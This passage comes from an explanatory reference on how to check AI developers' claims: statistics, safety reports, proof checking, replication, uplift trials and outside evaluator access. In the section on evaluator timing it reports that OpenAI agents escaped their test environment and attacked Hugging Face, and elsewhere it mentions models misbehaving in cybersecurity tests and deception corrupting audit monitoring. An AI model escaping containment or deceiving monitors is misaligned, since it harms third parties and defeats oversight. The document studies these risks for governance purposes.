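However, episodes of the same task are probably not independent. A robot that fails to open a door once is likely to fail again. Suppose that the testers ran each task ten times, and that runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.3, where 0 would mean that they are unrelated and 1 that they always end the same way. The variance of the score (the square of its standard error) then grows by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

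1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7

The 100 episodes now carry only as much information as about 27 independent ones (100/3.7). The standard error grows by a factor of √3.7, from 0.049 to 0.094, and the margin grows to about 18 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 43% to 79%. A stricter formula that accounts for having only ten tasks gives a margin of about 21 points.

Running the same ten tasks more often would barely reduce the margin of error. Even with unlimited runs, it would be about 17 points, because ten tasks are a small sample of what a robot might have to do. Running a hundred different tasks once each would reduce it to 10 points. But if the claim is only about the original ten tasks, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty, and the margin is about 8 points. So readers can't work out the right margin until they know exactly what the developer is claiming.

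Rankings are even less certain, because both scores could be off. Suppose a rival model scored 51%. The margin of error on the ten-point gap would be about 14 points if all episodes were independent, and about 26 with the correlation of 0.3 and different tasks for each model. Both margins are larger than the gap, so readers couldn't tell which model is better. If both models faced the same ten tasks, an easy task would help both of them, and comparing them task by task could cut the margin to about 11 points. Readers can make that comparison only if the report gives the results for each task. They could also use those results to estimate the real correlation, since 0.3 is an assumption.

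### From scores to safety conclusions

A developer can report every score properly without explaining why the scores mean its model is safe. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, found this gap in reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In its report on o3, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats, but had not reached that point. The model matched or beat human experts on three of OpenAI's four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI called it nearly saturated. OpenAI did not explain why a model with these scores was still below the danger threshold, or what scores would have put it above.

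One good explanation may be that a novice could get expert answers from o3 and still lack the practical skill to use them in a laboratory. But OpenAI would have to make that argument and give evidence for it.

Readers usually can't find the missing reasoning in company policies either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, which is partly to be expected because those industries have had decades to develop their practices. But every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without any measurable condition, so an outsider can't tell which test result would lead a company to hold back a model.

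The newest system cards explain individual tests better than earlier ones did. In the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic grouped its automated biology tests by the relevant threat, and added two uplift trials and experts' attempts to get dangerous help from the model. In an August update to its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI warned that the error rates came from deliberately difficult conversations and did not represent ordinary use. Anthropic also publishes corrections. In June it admitted that the card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had described a grading change that was not part of the published runs.

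Reporting on how scores lead to a conclusion has improved less. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic now relies less on fixed thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. This is reasonable when no single test is decisive, but outsiders have a harder time knowing what would have changed the company's conclusion. As a compromise, Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish in advance an indicative set of results that would signal higher risk, without committing to act on them.

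Anthropic also still argues by comparing a model with a more capable one. In 2025 Stein-Perlman objected that Sonnet 4 could be dangerous even if it was weaker than Opus 4, since Anthropic thought Opus 4 might be dangerous. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic again pointed out that it had more capable models. The argument is better in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, because the stronger model was Fable 5, and Anthropic had judged the risk of harmful behaviour by Fable 5 itself to be very low.

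But such a comparison is only as reliable as the earlier judgement. In a later card, for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk from very low to low because companies had disclosed incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Readers need a clear reason like this for a change, but anyone who had relied on the Opus 5 card would still have to ask whether the Fable 5 judgement was also too optimistic. McCaslin and colleagues warn of a "ratcheting" effect, in which each model looks acceptable compared with the previous one while the absolute danger rises.

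### Whether the evidence has to be public

After a series of incidents in summer 2026, many people proposed that outside evaluators should audit companies' safety claims. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that this was premature for the risk of humans losing control of AI systems. Companies' claims about this risk are too vague for auditors to prove or disprove. Auditors also need a standard to check against, and nobody can write a good one until scientists and companies share an understanding of how large the risk is and which precautions work. Cotra concluded that the most urgent need is for much more evidence.

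Cotra gives three reasons for publishing that evidence and not just showing it to auditors. Competitors find it legally and socially difficult to exchange details in private, so they learn about each other's precautions mainly from published papers and system cards. Publication also lets outside scientists examine the evidence, and they would suffer from a catastrophe but have less to gain than company employees from moving fast. Finally, it allows others to judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator.

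The argument is most convincing for loss of control, where measurement methods barely exist. Private access can work well for some narrower claims, as it did when the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview's hacking skills. But the institute then published its findings. Otherwise, the public would have had to trust the institute's conclusions without seeing the evidence. Cotra's employer could benefit from greater demand for outside investigations, though Cotra also wants evaluators to open their own work to criticism.

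Developers who publish their evidence may give away trade secrets. Reed and colleagues suspect that companies leave out details of elicitation partly because these are commercially valuable or could help attackers. They suggest showing the details to an independent party, which would then publicly confirm that the methods were sound. This protects the secrets, but readers have to trust that party's judgement, which Cotra hopes to avoid. METR also compromised when it investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by publishing an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code.

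Reporting also takes staff time, and safety teams often work under intense pressure before a release. McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template and found that a few sentences are enough for many criteria. Six tests with about fifteen questions each would still require about ninety answers, but a team that has run a test carefully should already know most of them. If it doesn't know something, such as how long the human experts had, it should tell readers that too.

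Publishing a test can also spoil it through contamination. STREAM requires only one example question, with dangerous parts removed. One of Anthropic's private tests on biological weapons has just 33 questions, so publishing one would use up 3% of it. Anthropic could avoid this loss by writing an extra question for the report.

A standard can also limit the work it creates by requiring less when less is at stake. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes this for research papers, in a code of eight principles that include full reporting, independent verification and explicit accounting for uncertainty. Researchers exploring an early idea would mainly have to label their guesses, list the uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. Those who claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk would need an independent replication or an adversarial test of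 the result. A claim used to justify releasing a model would have to meet all eight principles, apart from documented exceptions for dangerous information.

In a pilot study of ten papers on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and because the sample is small, the true share of papers with such a check could be as high as 28%. Even so, the result suggests that the verification requirement would change common practice.

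It makes sense for company reports, too, to provide more evidence when the stakes are higher. But authors do not control how others use their claims, so if officials want to base a decision on an exploratory result, somebody should first do the checks that its author was allowed to skip.

### Signs of a weak report

Readers who don't have time to score a whole report can look for four warning signs. They mean that the evidence is incomplete, though the claim may still be true.

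1. *There is no human baseline.* Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six chemical and biological tests only with those of other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini was ahead on three tests and plausibly level on the other three. One of these comparisons is unfair to the experts, who took the harder version of the virology test.

2. *The developer may have selected the runs.* Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 33 questions correctly. It will average 50%, but the best of ten runs will typically reach about 63% and the worst about 37%. A company advertising its model would be tempted to report the best run, and a company arguing that the model is safe would be tempted to report the worst. McCaslin and colleagues expect the average and the maximum to be the most informative figures in most cases, since a single dangerous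 answer can matter.

3. *There is no account of failed elicitation.* Stein-Perlman describes a set of hacking tests on which a Meta model's score rose from 5% to 100% when other researchers repeated them with a better set-up. Refusals can also hide ability. When SecureBio compared a pre-release model with its rivals on biology tests, it noted that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some sets.

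4. *The conclusion does not follow from the scores.* OpenAI ruled out dangerous hacking abilities partly because its models could not "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level challenges. Yet its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them, Stein-Perlman points out, and OpenAI had not said what percentage would be sufficient.

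## Checking and replicating results

Even when a report is thorough, readers still have to trust that the results are real and would hold up elsewhere. Other people can check this in several ways, listed here from least to most resource-intensive.

| Check | What it takes | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying a result that carries its own proof | Minutes or hours of computing, and someone to check the wording | This particular result is correct |
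| Rerunning the original test | The same model, questions, settings and tools | The reported score was real |
| Testing the same ability afresh | New questions or a new method | The ability extends beyond the original test |
| Experimenting on people or real work | Months of work, often with a hundred or more participants | The system changes what people achieve |

A modest claim takes little effort to check. A company can show that its model has solved a mathematical problem by publishing the solution, but showing that the model makes novices better at laboratory work requires watching novices work.

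### Results that carry their own proof

Some results are hard to find and easy to check. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in a casual social media post that the Jacobian conjecture was false. Alpöge had used the company's model Fable 5, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space around each point. If it is the same non-zero number everywhere, the conjecture held, then another polynomial map can undo the first one. The counterexample turns (*x*, *y*, *z*) into these three numbers:

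(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

Anyone can check half of the claim by hand. The inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all produce (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse. The other half, that the determinant is −2 everywhere, takes a brief calculation. Finding the map was much harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao explains that a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 adjustable coefficients, while a map built from three such polynomials would have to satisfy 1,299 equations, so a brute-force search was very unlikely to succeed. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) is an independent machine check dated the day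 of the announcement.

Most proofs are too long to check this way. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, OpenAI announced a proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The Next Web objected the same day that OpenAI had described the result on a press call without publishing the proof. OpenAI then released a written proof of about a hundred pages and a second version in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step of an argument. Cook (2026) points out in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that writing such formal proofs was extremely tedious until very recently. GPT-6 Astra wrote and verified the Lean version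 in 17 hours, and anyone can repeat the check with two commands by following the instructions in OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*.

People still have to make sure that the software has checked the right thing. *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025), an online discussion that Jason Rute started among Lean users, lists several ways a proof can wrongly pass. The statement may not be the intended one, the author may have added an assumption, or the proof may exploit a fault in Lean. Some proofs in a 2025 paper on the model DeepSeek-Prover V2 were invalid because a bug in an old version of Lean let failed steps through without a warning. A routine listing of the proofs' assumptions would have exposed them. A tool called Comparator guards against changed statements by comparing the proof with a statement that a trusted person wrote beforehand. This works best for famous problems.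 The Clay Mathematics Institute published an official description of the Navier–Stokes problem in 2000, but few lemmas in ordinary papers have anything similar.

The check also covers only the Lean version of a proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The statement is true, but the proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof with the correct factors. A reader who saw only that the Lean code passed might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

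Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. For example, one estimate in the written proof assumes control of four extra derivatives (rates of change) of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five, so it is weaker. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. The theorem is proved either way, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the written version should check it first.

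### What the Navier–Stokes proof leaves open

Checking that a proof is correct does not establish who deserves credit for it. Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released results that Buckmaster and Alpöge had obtained on closely related equations using several AI models, including OpenAI's. In a public statement, Buckmaster (2026) described putting all the project's drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and asking OpenAI whether its model had trained on them. Buckmaster said OpenAI did not answer the question about training, and stressed that this was not an accusation.

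OpenAI says in its announcement that its researchers and agents saw none of this work before its release. It considers it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. According to Live Science, OpenAI also says that prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's proof followed a method similar to the pair's, but OpenAI says the proofs differ significantly. Similarity would not prove copying, because both teams drew on earlier mathematicians' work. The European Mathematical Society (2026) described OpenAI's strategy as closely related to one that Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had suggested. Checking the proofs in Lean cannot settle any of this, as the mathematician Olga Holtz argued in a post quoted in *No. 025* (Torres, 2026).

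It is also unclear how much the AI did alone, which matters more for a capability claim. Buckmaster recalls hearing at first that the model had received only the problem statement. OpenAI's published account describes a good deal of steering. Staff gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents, moved agents from other problems after a related one was solved, showed them that solution, and used Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. The proof therefore shows that this combination of people and about 10,000 agents could solve the problem, but not whether the model could have done so without that steering or how often such an effort succeeds.

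Nobody outside OpenAI could rerun the effort, because the model is internal and the computing cost several million dollars, an OpenAI researcher told Quanta Magazine (*AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). The next best evidence would be the agents' 2.7 million messages to each other. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge its prompts. Publishing the prompts and messages would let others judge how much the staff contributed, but only training records could show whether the pair's drafts had reached the model.

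### Rerunning a test

A checker can confirm a claimed score by rerunning the test if they can recreate the original conditions, but often the model itself has changed. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed sixteen experts who had run experiments on AI assistance. One had planned a cybersecurity study around a publicly available model, which then began to refuse many more requests. The developer had updated the model under the same name, and the researcher could no longer use the old version.

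Developers could prevent this by giving every version its own label and keeping a fixed copy available for as long as a study lasts. They could also archive retired models and let researchers use them on request in a secure setting. Keeping every old model running for the public would be expensive, but storing a copy and starting it up occasionally should cost much less.

Tools cause a similar problem, because a model may search the web or run code without the user seeing everything it did. Releasing full transcripts of the prompts, tool use and answers lets outsiders check whether the model looked up a solution. They can also regrade the answers without paying for a new run. But transcripts reveal the test questions and sometimes dangerous details, so a developer may have to give them to a neutral party or wait to release them until the test is no longer in use.

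Even under identical conditions, two honest runs will usually produce different scores, because models choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model solves 80% of 500 tasks on average. If it has an 80% chance of solving each task, two runs will differ by no more than about 5 points 19 times out of 20. If it instead always solves 70% of the tasks, never solves 10%, and has an even chance on each of the rest, that range shrinks to less than 3 points. A 4-point gap would therefore be suspicious only in the second case. Checkers can tell the cases apart if the developer publishes results for each task from several runs.

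Repeated runs also cost money, especially when agents work on each task for hours. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) suggests that publicly funded computing centres provide processors for these runs. This would help most if researchers could use the processors to check other people's claims, since university groups seldom have money to spare for confirming a company's score.

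### Testing the same ability afresh

Rerunning a test repeats any flaws in it, so checking a claim about an AI's ability requires a different test. In July 2025, for example, critics tried new versions of Apple's puzzles.

A neutral party can guard against contamination by keeping a set of unpublished questions and testing every model on them, as NIST has begun to do. The questions may not stay secret, because testing a model on its developer's computers requires sending them there. The neutral party therefore needs the developer to agree not to store the questions, and should replace some of them after each round of testing.

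A claim can be true even if an attempt to replicate it fails. If a study only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and its estimate of the effect was exactly right, an identical study would reach the threshold only about half the time. Replications therefore need larger samples than the originals, and one failed replication is a reason to test again.

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams argue for stricter rules in AI based on systematic attempts to repeat published results in other sciences. (They use "reproducibility" for what this reference calls replication.) In economics, a 2006 study could replicate 14 of 62 papers from a journal that required authors to share their data. A cancer biology project set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers but managed only 50, and the effects were on average 85% smaller than in the originals. In psychology, researchers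 repeated 100 studies and got a significant result in the same direction for 36% of them.

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams fear that AI is heading the same way. Publications in information and computer science grew by 72% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 12 to 34% in the six other fields they counted. If many of the new papers are unreliable, officials can't tell which risks deserve attention, and companies that know more than their regulators can take advantage of the confusion. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams recommend that AI researchers preregister their experiments, use larger samples and publish negative results, and that governments demand these standards.

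Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams's best-known example of the harm is a 2010 economics paper, "Growth in a Time of Debt", which linked high public debt to slow growth. Others later found errors in its calculations. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams connect the paper to European debt limits and British austerity, but they probably overstate its influence. The Maastricht Treaty had already set the European Union's debt ceiling at 60% of national income in 1992.

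The comparison shows that respected fields can publish many results that do not hold up, but not how common such results are in AI. The closest measure that Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams offer is the number of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, that mention the code-sharing site GitHub, and they admit that shared code is weak evidence that a finding is true. They also give little evidence of how much the rules have helped in the other fields. Still, larger samples are easy to get in most AI research, because researchers can ask a model more questions without recruiting more volunteers. Preregistration takes more effort, and researchers who have tried it report more stress and longer projects, though on the whole they recommend it.

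### How shared tests changed speech research

A 1954 demonstration of machine translation led its promoters to expect useful systems within about five years. In 1966 ALPAC, a US government advisory committee led by John Pierce of Bell Labs, reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. The committee saw no "immediate or predictable prospect" of a useful system. Sponsors lost trust in the research, and US funding nearly stopped for over a decade.

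In a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, Pierce compared the appeal of speech recognition to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. He complained that researchers built elaborate systems without gaining any clear knowledge from them. "The work has been an experience, not an experiment," he wrote. Many AI demonstrations are still open to this objection.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for a speech programme from 1971 to 1976 and then let it end. When it returned to the field in the 1980s, it organised the work around shared tasks. Every team received the same recordings for developing its system. The national standards body, now called NIST, held back other recordings for the test and scored every system by its word error rate:

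word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

Here *S* is the number of words the system replaced with other words, *D* the number it missed, *I* the number it added and *N* the number of words spoken. If a speaker says "the ship left port at noon" and the system writes "the ship left fort at about noon", it has made one substitution and one insertion in six words, an error rate of 33%. The teams then met to compare scores and explain their methods.

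This arrangement addressed Pierce's complaint. Teams could no longer choose flattering examples or grade their own work, and DARPA could see whether the research it funded was making progress. A small group with a good idea could prove it against a famous laboratory on equal terms. Everyone could copy what worked, and error rates fell on one task after another.

The shared tests also narrowed the research. The word error rate counts every word equally, so dropping "not" from an order is scored the same as dropping "the". Teams had little reason to work on problems the score didn't measure or to pursue an approach that would score worse for its first few years. Machine translation later had the same difficulty with BLEU, an automatic score that counts the words and phrases a translation shares with human ones. In NIST's 2005 test of Arabic-to-English translation, the entry that human judges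 ranked first came sixth by BLEU.

Today's benchmarks developed from these shared tasks but often lack the neutral scorer and the hidden test. Restoring both would help most where several developers claim the same well-defined ability, but it would not show whether that ability is useful or dangerous in practice.

### Trials with people

An uplift study can address that question by comparing people with and without AI help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Everyone worked alone, without instruction, for up to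 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

The main measure was how many people completed three tasks that together resemble the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with AI help did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant, but with only nine successes, the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. Its 95% interval puts the completion rate with AI anywhere from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate.

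Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, much higher than the rates they saw. They calculate that, at the observed rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula, an 80% chance would have required about 310 people in each group, four times as many as took part.

The other results suggest a small benefit from AI. In growing cells, the easiest of the three tasks, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. An analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that the success rate for a typical task was 1.4 times as high with AI, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished,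 so its result is better treated as a hypothesis to test in the next trial than as a finding.

The models had done well on biology benchmarks, but their scores were a poor guide to how much they helped novices, who struggled to get the same quality of help from them. The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and the novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

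AI may still help novices with biology despite these findings. Developers have since released several generations of better models, newer specialised tools make fewer of the errors that held participants back, and people have had more practice with AI. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. They switched off the models' safety classifiers, so the classifiers didn't cause the trial to understate the risk. But they tested ordinary students, and determined attackers might have persisted for longer or used better tools. In other ways the trial was easier than reality, since the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and simplified some tasks.

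Even a larger trial would have some of these problems. Paskov and colleagues found that the experts they interviewed struggled to keep both the AI and the comparison group fixed. In Hong's trial, GPT-5 became available on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end. Everyone in the AI group got each model at the same time, so the comparison remained fair, but the trial measured the effect of a changing set of models.

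The comparison group is hard to define because AI is now built into search engines and other everyday software. It is also hard to keep that group from using AI, since participants can open a chatbot at home, whereas patients in a drug trial can't easily get the drug elsewhere. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the laboratory's devices and network, but four people in the internet group still reported using them occasionally. Excluding those four did not change the conclusions. Researchers can also separate the groups, or promise participants that they can admit to cheating without penalty.

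Participants always know whether they are using AI, and their expectations may affect how hard they try. Researchers can at least avoid telling graders which participants used AI, as Hong and colleagues did. Skill with AI varies, so Paskov and colleagues' experts suggest measuring it beforehand or giving everyone some training. Researchers also can't recruit terrorists or spies, so they have to study students and professionals instead, on one or two of the many routes an attacker might take.

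The greatest weakness of trials is that they take months and are expensive to repeat on the next model. Shared sets of tasks and agreed comparison groups would at least let later trials build on earlier ones. To measure effects on ordinary work, one expert proposed using companies' product launches. A company that can't give a new tool to everyone at once could choose the first users at random, and researchers could compare them with those still waiting.

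These suggestions come from a small and connected field. Hong also co-authored the interview study, and only one of the sixteen experts worked at an AI company. Of the sixteen experiments the experts discussed, three will probably never be published because of commercial or security concerns. If the unpublished trials found larger effects than the published ones, the public record would make AI look safer than it is, and outsiders could not tell.

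### Rewarding people who check

Checking other people's results does little for a researcher's career. Bommasani (2025) observes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that AI researchers give less prestige to work that synthesises existing evidence than to new findings. Replications probably bring even less prestige, because a successful one appears to add nothing and a failed one may make enemies.

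Competition for credit also makes original work harder to check. Buckmaster and Alpöge had wanted to spend weeks making AI-generated proofs readable, but published early after word of their progress reached OpenAI. Buckmaster apologised that one paper "can only be described as AI slop". Readers could still trust its theorem because the paper had a Lean version, but a paper reporting an experiment could not have offered that assurance. Companies also have commercial reasons to hold back their methods. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its system AlphaProof had solved difficult competition problems, but according to Scientific American, more than a year passed before the methods appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

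Conferences have made some effort to reward checking. NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist for authors and held workshops on preregistration in 2020 and 2021. Since 2018, a separate Reproducibility Challenge has invited researchers to repeat published work, and another workshop ran a contest for debunking common beliefs about deep learning. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams note that these initiatives attract few submissions compared with the main conferences. A track in the main programme would carry more weight, particularly if it accepted studies based on their plans, before anyone knew the results. Authors would then have no reason to hope for a dramatic failure or to leave a dull confirmation unpublished.

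Funders could also set aside part of each large grant for an outside team to repeat the main result. Knowing this from the start would give the original team a reason to keep its code, transcripts and model versions in order. Hiring committees could count a careful replication as a full publication, whether or not it confirmed the original result.

All of this needs reviewers, who are already overstretched. NeurIPS received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025. At three reviews each, that is more than 75,000 reviews. arXiv, where most AI researchers post papers before peer review, is also under strain. On 1 October 2026 it limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it called a stopgap in response to AI. It explained in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. Times Higher Education reported that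 submissions still rose to 42,152 in October.

The limit of two submissions a month may slow the flow of papers a little, but it could also discourage replications, because researchers will probably use their submissions for new findings. arXiv's moderators had complained of "thin papers of narrow scope", and a good replication often looks like one because it retests a single claim. Exempting preregistered replications from the limit would remove that disincentive without letting in many other papers.

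## Giving outside evaluators access and keeping them independent

Anyone with a computer can check a machine-readable proof, but testing an unreleased model requires its developer's cooperation. An outside evaluator depends on the developer for the model, for the information needed to interpret the results, and sometimes for money. Deeper access usually produces better evidence, but it also gives the developer more access to withdraw if it dislikes the findings.

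By late September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both pledged to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four organisations: METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which study how models behave, and Goodfire, which studies their inner workings.

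### What evaluators can see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the responses. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals and the ability to train it further. White-box access gives them access to all of the internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* also includes access to company records and staff, because risk also depends on how a company behaves.

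| Access | What it adds | Main weakness or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Evaluators can find obvious dangers before release | Results depend on which prompts they try |
| Versions without safeguards | They can tell a refusal from a lack of ability | A leak would help attackers |
| Raw written reasoning | They can see why a model failed or what it was planning | A model may not write everything down |
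| Output probabilities and further training | They can measure rare answers and bring out hidden abilities | The data can reveal the model's size and design |
| Full internals | They can look for abilities and intentions that outputs don't show | Theft of the design, or even of the weights |
| Company records | They can compare official policy with what staff did | The company may choose what to show |
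| Staff interviews | They can learn what the documents leave out | Staff may fear the consequences of speaking |

Deeper access, such as to a model's output probabilities, can save evaluators work. If a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, evaluators who can only send queries would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. Evaluators who can see the probability the model assigns to each next word fragment can calculate the chance of that answer directly. This works only for an exact wording, though, and most dangerous answers can be worded in countless ways.

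Companies can also share information about the training data, the tools and instructions the model will have, their own test results, and the safeguards. Even a little information helps. For example, an evaluator who has the model's standing instructions can tell whether it failed to answer because it lacked the knowledge or because it had been instructed not to. At the lowest level of disclosure, however, a company only makes assertions about its own test results. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. That is more useful than saying nothing, but METR has to take OpenAI's word for it.

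Every kind of access carries some security risk. The British defence think tank RUSI (2026) consulted 39 experts to map the risks of each type. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage most of these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire, and rooms where evaluators can read documents but not copy them. A company can also keep the weights on its own servers and let evaluators examine the model's internals there. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model when they wrote in January 2026. Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI now covers analysis of model internals, but mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers.

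### How long they have, and when

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run existing tests but can't design new ones, adapt tests to the model or repeat those that went wrong. A short deadline also makes other kinds of access less useful, because evaluators can't read a thousand pages of internal documents in four days.

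Longer tests may delay a release and take up staff time. The developer may also keep changing the model during testing, so that the evaluators end up testing a different version from the one the public gets.

In the most serious incident of 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment in July and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release, so giving evaluators more time just before release would not have helped. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) concludes for this reason that evaluators need to be present during development. Apollo would gain a larger role if companies agreed, but its point about timing holds regardless of who does the testing.

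### What each level lets an evaluator conclude

Charnock and colleagues define three access levels for tests of a single model.

At the first level of access, evaluators can query versions of the model with and without safeguards, read its raw reasoning and see basic information about its training and safeguards. They will probably find only obvious dangers, so this level suits minor updates and low-risk models. At the second level, they can also see output probabilities, train the model further and read a detailed description of the company's own tests. This lets them design tests for this particular model and test its safeguards rigorously. At the third level, they can see all of the model's internals and the full internal reports, and they have more than 20 business days. This should give the most accurate picture of what the model can do, and Charnock and colleagues suggest it when the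 decision to release the model depends on the result.

They think companies can reach the second level today. But even the first and lowest level requires at least 20 business days, so the outside tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not meet it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four assurance levels, which grade how confident an auditor can be about a company's safety and security as a whole. The paper comes from a large group led by Miles Brundage of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). The group also gives cost estimates for the levels but calls them very uncertain.

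| Level | Time and rough cost | What an auditor might conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Three weeks of testing turned up no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | The company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release rules this time | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
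| 3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | Computing records show no hidden training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware records confirm that the company kept to agreed limits, even if it tried to evade them | Completely new methods of evasion |

Auditors can catch mistakes and sloppiness at the lower two levels, but they need the upper two to catch a company that lies. At the first level, auditors trust most of what the company tells them. At the second, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but assume that the areas they sample are typical. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leaders. They describe the third as very difficult today and the fourth as infeasible.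 Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organizations would get more work if companies took this advice, though they would also have to follow the paper's strict rules on independence.

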